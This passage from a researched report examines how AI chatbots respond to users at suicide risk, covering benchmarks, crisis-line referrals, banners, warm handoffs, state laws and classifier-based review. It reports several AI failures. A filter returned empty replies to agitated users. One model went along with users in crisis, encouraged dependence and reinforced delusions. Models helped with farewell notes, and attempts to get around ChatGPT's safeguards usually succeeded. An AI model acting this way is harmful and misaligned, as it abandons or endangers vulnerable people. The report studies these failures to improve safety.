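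Part of this is a preference for a familiar style, since models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it. Some of the omissions may also be defensible. One of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed was frustrated by a chatbot that kept recommending a helpline, and a clinician's checklist might have given that chatbot full marks for providing resources. DistressBench can't show which of the two standards is better because it doesn't include people's reactions to the replies.

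### Whether replies improve as the danger grows

A responder should do more for someone who is about to act than for someone with passing thoughts of death. In DistressBench, assistants' scores barely changed with urgency, averaging 70.5% when the user was thinking about self-harm or suicide, 70.0% when the user was planning it and 71.9% when the user was acting on it. Replies to messages that stated harmful intent explicitly scored slightly lower than replies to vague messages.

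Models may still have written different things to different people, because each conversation has its own criteria. In a pilot study, *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration*, Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026) found that replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash included more safety steps at higher levels of risk. Both results can be true if the help a person needs increases with risk as fast as the help the model gives.

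Chatbots broadly match experts at the extremes of suicide risk but fail to tell the intermediate levels apart, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of eleven studies. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article on an app maker's website, describes a RAND study of this problem. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by risk, and three chatbots from late 2024 answered each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any of the questions rated most dangerous, but ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, compared with 73% of low-risk ones.

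The man who lost his job was probably somewhere in that middle range on his first evening, when he wrote that he could not see things getting better. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark the company built with more than 80 mental health experts, reports that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies. A model that responds well on the ninth night may still have missed the better opportunity to help on the first.

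In DistressBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned no text in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's agitation was escalating, but only 0.8% in those about suicide planning. Some filter apparently reacted to anger more than to danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. The rate for the next version, Fable 5.1, was 1.7%. A benchmark that rewards refusal would have counted each empty reply as a success, even though it leaves the person with less than a hard stop, which at least gives them a number to call.

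### Tests with a simulated person

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users based on 100 profiles, which vary in age, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and willingness to talk about them. Thirty profiles are high risk, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 no risk, so the test can also detect false alarms. Most of the researchers work at Spring Health, a mental health care company.

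The simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes, for up to 30 turns, and can leave if the conversation stops being useful. Many did leave, apparently out of frustration. A second model then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, which clinicians helped write. It rates whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and stayed within the limits of an AI. Clinicians who rated the same conversations agreed with one another at 0.77 on a scale similar to kappa, and the second model agreed with them about as well.

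VERA-MH is suited to testing an assistant confined to one conversation because it treats every conversation as separate, with no memory of earlier ones. It also scores only the text of the replies, not pop-up banners or any human review behind the scenes. Its main weakness is the simulated user. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation of this kind should look like, and transcripts of talk therapy are a poor guide because people write to chatbots more bluntly.

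In a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper, Bentley and colleagues applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models. Rein and colleagues report that the models were best at detecting risk and that none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the person to human care. They regard this as the strongest evidence that the recognition-action gap comes from the models and not from their own benchmark. The result does lend that view some support, because the two teams used different conversations, criteria and judges. But a score of 30 is not comparable with DistressBench's median of 70.3% for resources, because a conversation can lose marks on VERA-MH for a single fault, such as giving an overwhelming list of resources or failing to ask what is holding the person back.

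Both benchmarks also rely on AI judges. GeekWire describes another benchmark, mPACT from the company Mpathic, in which trained clinicians score each reply instead. Its main finding was again that models do little harm but give weak help.

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from a larger test of more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions released since May 2024. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people to human support much more often than older models did. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, not in the apps most people had used, so the apps may have improved more or less than these results suggest.

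Recent models still had trouble when the user's distress came with a practical task. Many helped with creative writing about suicide even when details suggested it was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study*, 2026). In these conversations, the signs of distress were in the same chat as the request. The man's question about his car and dog would be harder still, because the warning signs were in a different chat.

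### Specialised chatbots and crisis banners

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 24 chatbots marketed for mental health and five general-purpose ones. They sent each chatbot the same series of messages, which were modelled on the Columbia scale and moved from passive suicidal thoughts to a stated plan.

None of the 29 assistants gave a response the researchers considered adequate, and 15 met a relaxed standard. According to Moen's summary, those 15 included all five general-purpose chatbots but only 10 of the 24 mental health apps. Only five of the 29 ever asked directly about suicidal thoughts, although helpline volunteers learn to do this first.

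To meet the strict standard, a chatbot had to state plainly that it could not handle a suicidal crisis. Few models seem to volunteer anything like that, judging by DistressBench's 8.3%, so this requirement alone may account for many of the failures. The wrong phone numbers are harder to excuse, because a product can look up the right number in a maintained list, whatever the model writes. Of the 23 chatbots that offered an emergency number, only five gave the right one for the user's location at the first attempt. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that even after the user had named a country, only slightly more than half gave the correct local number.

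The test is more than a year old, and many of the apps will have changed, but a newer review, Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, is no more reassuring. It describes the market as unregulated and unstable. It also rates Wysa, an app with six million users that accepts children from age 13, as an unacceptable risk for teenagers.

The benchmarks mostly test models through the developer API, so they leave out banners and other parts of the finished product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare models tested this way with the consumer apps. Transluce found that, apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer. A banner can make up for a missing referral only if it appears when it should.

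*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, raises doubts about whether assistants reliably do what one conversation allows. The researchers tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 short, clinician-written cases. According to heise online's *ChatGPT Health*, the tool is supposed to show a banner reading "Help is available", with a link to crisis lines, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The study's abstract, reproduced by Medical Brief, reports that crisis messages appeared unpredictably, and more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one.

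Moen reports that a consumer health chatbot showed its banner in 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. Moen's summary doesn't name the product, but the figure appears to come from the same test. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 58%. Which cases the chatbot missed is more troubling than how many, because someone who has settled on a method is usually in greater danger.

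### Whether safeguards weaken in long chats

OpenAI and Anthropic admit that safeguards can weaken in long chats. Their transcripts could show how often this happens and after how many messages. Outside researchers have had to build their own tests, and no test has produced a clear result.

DistressBench doesn't establish whether assistants' replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on those with one, but these were different conversations graded on different lists of criteria, and the longer ones may have been harder or had more demanding lists. The judges also graded only the last reply, so a model that gave a crisis line in its first reply and then moved on to something else got no credit for it. Rein and colleagues tried to measure decline directly by asking clinicians to rate every reply. The clinicians agreed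 with one another hardly more than expected by chance, with a kappa of about 0.03, and the researchers withdrew the analysis. A fair test would place the same disclosure early in some chats and late in others, and compare the replies.

Three messages are also far too few to represent an evening's conversation. Because clinicians wrote the user's messages in advance, the second and third are the same whatever the model replies. The user doesn't get angrier or close the app after a cold reply, or calm down after a kind one. A fixed script makes it easier to compare models, but it cannot show how a model handles a person whose distress grows in response to its last reply.

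Rein and colleagues also studied 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each. Trained testers talked live with a single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and tried to draw out bad behaviour, succeeding in 18 of the 20. The model went along with a user in crisis instead of intervening in 15 conversations, encouraged emotional dependence in 10, and reinforced delusions in 10. So a persistent person can usually get this model to behave badly, and the failures resemble those in the lawsuits. But the testers labelled each conversation as a whole, so the results don't show when the model first went wrong. The testers were also trying to cause failures, and they used only one model, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see the same behaviour or whether other models would do better.

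In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-2 became less inviting as the conversation grew longer and the danger increased. Because length and danger increased together, either could have caused the change.

A 2026 study in the *Journal of Affective Disorders*, which Moen summarises, tested three chatbots on scenarios that grew more dangerous over seven days. On the last day, when the risk was highest, ChatGPT referred the user to human support in all nine of its runs, DeepSeek in four, and the companion app Replika in one. ChatGPT's record does not fit easily with a steady decline in safety over time. But deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards succeeded in six of nine tries, and nine runs per chatbot is a small sample.

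Few tests measure what changes when an assistant can draw on earlier chats. Common Sense Media assessed Claude in 2026 with memory on and with memory off, and OpenAI has tested its own safety summaries. Running the same scenario with memory on and off is the most direct way to find out what an assistant loses when it can see only one conversation, since the model and the user's messages stay the same. It would show, for example, whether an assistant with memory answers the question about the car and the dog differently.

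### What happens after the last message

Simulated users have no family to call and no life after the conversation, so none of these benchmarks measures what happens to a person afterwards. Rein and colleagues do not claim that a higher score means less real-world harm, and they advise against reading a score as a measure of care.

The score is only weakly linked to a clinician's overall opinion of a reply. During the checks on the judges, clinicians noted whether they would send each reply to the person. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and those they would not send met 58.2%. The clinicians barely agreed with one another about which replies they would send.

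Studying real conversations would remove the doubt about whether simulated users write like real ones. Stamatis and colleagues (2026), who argue that it is unknown how well simulated tests reflect the language people really use, audited more than 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where Stamatis works. But real transcripts don't show what users did after the last message either. To learn whether a better reply leads more people to call someone, see a doctor or survive the month, researchers would have to contact users later or link their chats to health records, with their consent. Ajmani and colleagues did ask people what they had done next, but very few of those people had been actively suicidal.

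## Does referring someone to a crisis line work?

When an assistant gives someone the number of a crisis line, four things have to happen before the referral can help. The product has to show the number, the person has to make contact, someone at the line has to answer, and the conversation has to do some good. Each step depends on the one before it, so the overall chance of success is a product:

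P(helped) = P(shown) × P(makes contact, once shown) × P(answered, once in contact) × P(helped, once answered)

This table uses invented numbers to illustrate how the losses multiply.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left out of 1,000 in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The product shows the number | 80% | 800 |
| The person makes contact | 10% | 80 |
| The line answers | 90% | 72 |
| The conversation helps | 60% | 43 |

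Only 43 people benefit, although three of the four steps work fairly well. Showing the number to everyone would raise the total to 54, and answering every call would raise it to 48. Doubling the share who make contact would raise it to 86.

The chain doesn't account for someone who sees the number, realises how serious things have become and rings a friend instead, or for someone who gets no answer and tries again. It is still useful because most studies measure only one step, and a good result at that step can mean little if another fails.

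### How many people use the number

Search advertising provides one of the few counts of how many calls follow when people are shown a crisis line. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a 16-day campaign in the United States in 2019. When someone searched Google for one of 28 suicide-related terms, or something close in meaning, an advertisement could appear that led to a page with a link to the national hotline. Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls to the hotline followed, or about one call for every 163 times the advertisement was shown.

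The paper's title calls it a randomised trial, but this part had no control group, so some of the callers might have found the number anyway. The count is also of searches, not people, and some of the searchers were probably students or worried relatives, so the share of people in danger who called could be well above 0.6%. In a second campaign, in Australia, the advertisement led to a page with personal stories, calming activities and links to services. People clicked on the advertisement in 6.3% of searches for help and 3.5% of searches that expressed suicidal thoughts or intent.

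Search engines also place helpline notices above their results. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied ten months of searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, while Bing showed them only in the first two. This allowed a comparison, though not a randomised one. They found no detectable difference in how often people searched for suicide again. They could not see telephone calls, so the notices may have prompted calls that the study missed. Their data suggest that the notices cause no harm.

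The only direct evidence on chatbot referrals is the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, in which none of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and only three said they would often or always be likely to contact one, so the survey may have attracted people who already preferred to avoid helplines.

Use of 988, the US crisis line that opened under that number in July 2022, is also low among people who might need it. In a 2023 national survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, 6% of adults with serious recent distress had used it for themselves, compared with 0.2% of those with no distress. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it. The figures may differ because crisis is a narrower category than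 serious distress, and because 988 had three more years to become known.

Many people don't follow up on referrals from human helpers either. A review by Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*, includes a study of callers to the US line whom counsellors had referred to mental health care. Only 44% went on to use it. Those callers had talked to a trained person, so a banner would probably do no better.

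### Two trials of ways to raise that share

Koko, an online service where strangers help one another through stressful situations, ran the first trial of an automated way to make people more likely to use a referral. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock published the results in 2019 in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. Morris co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company.

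The software assigned 39,450 new users at random to one of two versions of the service. It then scanned their posts, with human moderators deciding the uncertain cases, and identified 1,580 people who appeared to be in crisis. All of them received a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. Those in the control group then carried on as usual. The others first said how likely they were to use the crisis services. Anyone who did not choose "very likely" saw a menu of common worries, and tapping one brought up two or three sentences of reassurance or correction.

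Hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who received the extra questions, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. On those figures, the method leads one more person to use a service for every 11 who receive it.

However, only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone else is counted as not having used a service, the rates are 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more user for every 23 people. Jaroszewski and colleagues also relied on self-reports. Among participants who had told Koko at the start that they were not in crisis, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service. Some may have been hiding a real crisis at first, as the researchers suggest, but others may have counted looking briefly at a website as "trying" a service.

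A later Dutch trial measured behaviour directly and found no such benefit. The national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, offers an anonymous online test for suicidal thoughts. About 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people with severe scores who did not expect to make contact. Each participant picked a reason for their reluctance from a list. Half then read a message addressing that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, while the control group read the standard advice.

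Of those who read the tailored message and finished the trial, 33.1% used the link to the helpline at the end, compared with 35.7% of the control group. Given the uncertainty in this result, the tailored message could have raised use of the link to about 40% or lowered it to about 26%, but an improvement as large as Koko's is unlikely. People who read the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but nobody could check whether they did because the helpline is anonymous.

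The results may differ because asking people what is stopping them does more good than the answer they then receive. Both Dutch groups were asked that question, but Koko's control group was not. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their trial could not separate the effect of the question from that of the information. The Dutch participants may also have been harder to persuade, because the trial excluded people who already expected to call.

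The layout of the last page may matter too. It gave people two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", and at least 22% of everyone who entered the trial chose the helpline. That is more than double the test's usual rate, even though the trial had excluded the people most willing to use a helpline. The participants were volunteers, so this comparison is only suggestive, but designers could easily test the layout. For example, a chatbot might ask what is making it hard to call, then end its message with a single button that opens a chat with a counsellor.

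### Why people avoid crisis lines

In the Koko trial, only 21.8% of the people asked said they were "very likely" to use the services. The others could choose more than one reason. The most common was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police to come (42.5%). Other reasons included feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%), not trusting professionals (19.7%) and not having a phone (13.7%).

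Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people also hide suicidal thoughts because they fear a forced hospital stay, which can follow a police visit. The worry has some basis, since *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* links police attendance at such crises to arrests, injuries and shootings. Koko told its users that police visits happened in fewer than 1% of cases. An assistant can also say that they are rare, but it should not promise that one will never happen, because the crisis line makes that decision.

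Other people think they don't deserve the help. In the Dutch trial, the most common reason for not making contact was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", although everyone who chose it had severe suicidal thoughts. About a fifth doubted the helpline could help, and nearly as many were scared to talk about their feelings. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 33% turned to AI because they feared people would judge them, and 26% because they did not want to be a burden.

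Unlike a banner, an assistant can ask why someone is reluctant to call a crisis line and respond to that reason. Reassurance about the police, for example, won't help someone who thinks the line is for worse cases. No trial has yet tested whether more people call when a modern chatbot asks and responds in this way.

### Whether anyone answers

A person who contacts a crisis line may have to wait or may get no answer. In 2020, two years before 988 opened, the US national line responded to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. Those channels matter for people referred by a chatbot. In the Koko trial, about three times as many people reported using a text line as a telephone hotline.

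The service has grown considerably since then. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, found that the service received 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier, and nearly 50% more than two years earlier. States also answered more calls themselves, which makes it more likely that the counsellor knows the local services. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*, a report by Congress's auditors, concluded that operations stayed relatively consistent in 2025 while contacts rose.

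Neither finding shows how long a person waits at one in the morning. KSL's *Utah 988 lifeline sees summer increase in calls* reports a 90% answer rate for Utah's centre in summer 2026, but the centre supplied that figure itself, and one state's rate can't be generalised to the whole country. Answer rates by hour and by channel would be more useful, because a good daily average can hide long waits at night.

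A crisis line can also change what it offers. According to KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026), 988 had a dedicated service for LGBTQ young people from March 2023 until the US government ended it in July 2025, and the government was restoring it in October 2026. KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reported that its use was recovering quickly by December. A model that had learned about the service before it closed could have kept directing teenagers to it for more than a year while it was unavailable.

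### Whether the conversation helps

The evidence that crisis lines help is encouraging, but the studies are weakly designed. Spahn and colleagues found 24 studies of easily accessible services for adults with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, including 16 of calls or text-based help. Distress and suicidal thoughts fell in nearly all of those 16. The exception was a moderated online forum where people supported one another. After a visit, 35% of those surveyed felt better, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse.

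Most of these studies compared the same people before and after contact. On the US Veterans Crisis Line, independent coders rated the first and last parts of calls from 647 people and found that distress, suicidal thoughts and urgency had decreased. Callers to Lebanon's national helpline rated their own distress at the start and end of 4,657 calls, and a Belgian helpline used an automated survey to question 487 callers before and after their calls. All three found improvement, but none had a control group.

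Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the call. People tend to ring when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later whatever they did. Callers who hang up in frustration are also less likely to complete a survey at the end. A few studies did compare groups, but they compared one kind of help with another. Callers improved more when their counsellor had taken a particular suicide-prevention course, for example, which suggests that what the counsellor does matters. In a Canadian study, volunteers and paid staff did equally well.

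A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026 looked at deaths instead. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that the researchers used earlier trends to project 39,901 suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 in the period after 988 opened. The actual number was 35,529, or 11% lower. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls rose most, compared with 10.6% in the states with low uptake.

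The difference between states is what one would expect if the line saves lives. But the comparison was not randomised, and measuring against a projection attributes to 988 the effects of anything else that changed after July 2022, such as the country's recovery from the pandemic. The 10.6% drop in states with low uptake suggests that other causes may have contributed. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports that the researchers could not name 988 as the sole cause. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), an assessment from a children's hospital research centre, also says the data do not show causality but calls them strong early evidence.

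There is good reason to want more people to contact a crisis line, but the study doesn't show that a chatbot's referral leads them to contact one.

### How Claude's banner works

According to Anthropic's published protocol, the classifier that triggers the crisis-services banner in the Claude app responds to possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and also to fiction about suicide and requests for advice on helping someone else.

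The banner offers helplines based on the user's location. They come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified services in more than 170 countries, according to Anthropic. In the United States the user sees 988 and a text line, and in Britain the Samaritans. The user can call, text or open an online chat, depending on what the service offers.

The other option is a safety plan tool from Koko, now a nonprofit. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the plan takes about five minutes, requires no account and is available in nine languages. People fill it in one part at a time and can do so while they wait for a helpline to answer. Koko's trial tested a different product, so its results don't apply to this tool. Anthropic advises contacting a helpline first in a crisis and making the plan at a steadier moment.

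Anthropic does not share the conversation or any account details with the helpline or Koko, and using the banner does not affect the account. The user can dismiss the banner, and after it appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. The directory remains available on its own web page throughout.

Passing nothing on to the helpline protects people who fear exposure, but they then have to explain everything again to a stranger. The helpline also can't tell Anthropic whether a particular user got through. Anthropic could still count how often people tap the banner, but its protocol gives no figures for banners shown, taps or contacts.

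The banner's two-hour pause spares people the repetition that frustrated one respondent in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues. But someone may trigger the banner with a vague remark and then state a plan while it is still hidden, when any referral depends on what the model writes. Anthropic describes no exception for a conversation that becomes more dangerous. A sensible exception would be to show the banner again as soon as the classifier detects a clear rise in risk.

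### What a warm handoff would need

Claude's banner is a well-made cold referral. The best-known evidence for replacing it with a warm handoff is the research on adolescents that Saltz and Leibowicz cite, in which warm handoffs did better than electronic referrals. An electronic referral usually sends the patient's details from one service to the next, which a banner doesn't do, so the advantage over a banner might be larger. But a person introduced those adolescents to the next service, and nobody has shown that an introduction by software has the same effect.

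A chatbot would need several things in place before it could offer this:

- **Consent.** The assistant would ask before connecting anyone, and would explain beforehand when the line might send emergency services. People who fear the police need to know this before they agree.
- **A live connection.** The counsellor would preferably join in the same window, since "I just want to chat" was the most common reason for avoiding crisis services in the Koko trial. The assistant should say that a person has joined only after the line's software confirms it.
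- **A summary the person approves.** The assistant could draft three or four sentences about what has happened so that the person needn't start again. The person should be able to edit them or send nothing.
- **Capacity.** Somebody has to be free to answer, at night as well as during the day.

The handoff to a crisis line should require as little information as possible. A study in the review by Spahn and colleagues found that many people left a Canadian suicide prevention platform when it asked for personal details before connecting them. Requiring a summary or a name might drive away the people the handoff is meant to help.

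Capacity may be the hardest requirement to meet. OpenAI's 2025 estimate was roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week. If one in twenty of them accepted a handoff, crisis lines would receive 60,000 contacts a week, spread over many countries. In its first two years, 988 received more than 10 million contacts, or roughly 96,000 a week. A popular chatbot could therefore send enough people to lengthen the wait for everyone, including callers who have never used a chatbot. A company offering warm handoffs would probably have to help pay for the counsellors.

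Neither Claude's banner nor OpenAI's Trusted Contact connects the user to a counsellor. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected users to one.

### What state laws require

Some US states now require a referral. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or talk about harming themselves.

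From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts, and may not include users' personal information in the report.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to show users a notice referring them to crisis services. Unlike California's law, it does not require annual reports. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, but its law does not require a crisis referral.

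California's reports will not show whether referral works, because they count notices, which are only the first step of the chain. A company could comply fully even if nobody ever called. If it reported 100,000 notices, that could mean that its software finds most people in crisis, or that it often flags novelists who are writing about one. The count would also fall if the company hid its banner for four hours instead of two, even if just as many people were in danger.

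Ajmani and colleagues criticise crisis protocols of this kind, including those in state legislation, for treating a crisis as a matter of detecting risk and then displaying a helpline. A law could encourage companies to do more by requiring results beyond the display of a helpline.

Without identifying anyone, companies could report how many different users saw a crisis-line notice and how many tapped on it, and a crisis line could count the contacts that came from a particular chatbot and the share it answered. Companies could also assign two versions of a banner at random, as Koko did with its service, and publish which one led more people to a counsellor. Measuring whether the contact helped those people would still require some follow-up, with their consent.

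### The banner on the ninth night

Suppose the man who lost his job is using an assistant designed like Claude. He doesn't mention suicide on the first evening, so he may not trigger the classifier, and his question about the car and the dog on day four is even less likely to. If the assistant mentioned a crisis line on the first evening, he might well think his problems weren't serious enough to call, so it would have to add that people also call when they have just had a terrible week.

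On the ninth night his message is explicit, and the banner should appear at once with 988 and a text line. We can't estimate well from the evidence how likely he is to use either. In the Dutch trial, older people were less likely than younger ones to follow the link, and men make up only about a fifth of that helpline's chat users. He has also kept his trouble from his only close relative, which suggests he finds it hard to ask for help. If he does text the line, he will have to explain the job and the eleven years again.

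A warm handoff would spare him that. He could tap once, approve three sentences about the job and what he has decided, and wait for a counsellor to write in the same window. But the assistant would need his agreement first, and he has stopped answering. The banner is still on his screen. He may be reading it, he may be talking to a counsellor, or he may have put the phone down. Under this design, neither the assistant nor the crisis line can find out which.

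## Can automated flags and human reviewers find the right conversations in time?

A company that wants to do more than show a phone number has to work out which of its users are in danger. Its staff can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, so software has to choose which ones they read.

When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, it explained how it decides whether to alert the person a user has named. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scans conversations for talk of self-harm. If a conversation suggests a serious safety concern, the system flags it, and ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact and suggests ways to start talking to that person. A small team of specially trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI sends an alert only if they agree that the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

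Software can check every message within seconds but often misjudges context, so human reviewers read the conversations it flags. A reviewer can tell a novelist's farewell scene from a real farewell, but reading takes time. The process works only if the software flags the right conversations and no more than the reviewers can handle.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with real signs of risk whom a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without such signs whom it correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really do show signs of risk, and it depends heavily on how common those signs are:

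positive predictive value = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

The table below shows how a hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% would perform on one million weekly users. In this example, 1,500 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%.

| | Explicit signs | No explicit signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
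| Flagged | 1,350 | 4,993 | 6,343 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 993,507 | 993,657 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 21% of the flagged people show explicit signs. The classifier wrongly flags just one in 200 users without such signs, but there are so many of these users that false flags outnumber true ones by almost four to one. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote to its estimate, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

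This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents cite OpenAI's documentation as evidence that its moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In the example above, a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.85% accurate.

Real classifiers vary widely in how many crises they catch. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by the health technology company Verily, where most of them work, on 1,800 messages written by language models and labelled by clinicians. Half described a crisis, from suicide to abuse, and half concerned routine health matters such as appointments and insurance. Verily's filter caught 99.0% of the crises and correctly left 99.2% of the routine messages unflagged. A general-purpose moderation model from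 OpenAI left 99.9% of the routine messages unflagged but caught only 41.9% of the crises, partly because it has no categories for some of them. This model may not be the classifier that OpenAI uses for Trusted Contact.

Nelson and colleagues report that when 2% of messages describe a crisis, 71.6% of the flags from Verily's filter are correct. OpenAI estimates that the rate among ChatGPT messages is 0.05%, and at that rate about 6% of the flags would be correct. The filter did worse on a second set of messages, written by people, where it wrongly flagged about one in seven of the safe ones. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms are inevitable and that people have to check the flags.

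These rates are for single messages, and a person may send dozens in a week. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 200, someone who sent 50 would have a 22% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors were independent. In practice the errors would cluster around certain people, so a crime writer might trigger flags every day while an accountant might never trigger one.

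Missed cases are even harder to count than false alarms. In the example, 150 of the 993,657 unflagged users show explicit signs, so a company that checked 10,000 unflagged users at random would expect to find one or two. Measuring a classifier's sensitivity on real conversations therefore requires reviewing many unflagged users, and a company that reviews only flagged users won't learn whom it missed.

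### How many reviewers it would take

At 800 million weekly users, the hypothetical classifier would flag about five million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take reviewers about 423,000 hours a week, the equivalent of more than 10,000 full-time jobs. Five minutes is also a short time to read a long conversation and decide whether a stranger means what they wrote.

A company can reduce the reviewers' work by raising the threshold, the score at which the software flags a conversation. Suppose a stricter setting raised specificity to 99.95% but lowered sensitivity to 60%. Almost two thirds of the flags would then be correct, and about 2,300 reviewers could read them. But the software would miss 480,000 people with explicit signs each week, instead of 120,000. A team small enough to fit in one office would need a far higher threshold and would miss even more people.

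The other way to save work is to cover fewer users. Trusted Contact applies only to adults who have named someone who has accepted the role. If 1% of users had enrolled and they resembled everyone else, about 106 reviewers could read all their flags at the original threshold. People who enrol are probably at higher risk than average, so more reviewers would be needed. A small team is plausible only because the process leaves out most people who show signs of risk.

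OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the team or the number of flags it handles. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has millions of ChatGPT messages to get through and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

An outside test in October 2026 also suggests that the system misses a lot. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. No parent received an alert about these conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

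Two alerts for 450 prompts can't give us a detection rate, because one conversation can contain many prompts but deserve only one alert. The dozen accounts that produced no alerts are more worrying. If each deserved an alert and the system caught even half of such cases independently, it would almost never miss them all. A single fault, such as accounts that had not linked properly, could explain the whole result, as could a threshold set too high, and in either case the parents would not have been alerted.

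### What a reviewer can and cannot predict

Most people who express suicidal thoughts, even explicitly, do not go on to attempt suicide. If a classifier detected these thoughts perfectly, a reviewer would still find it hard to judge who will make an attempt, and when.

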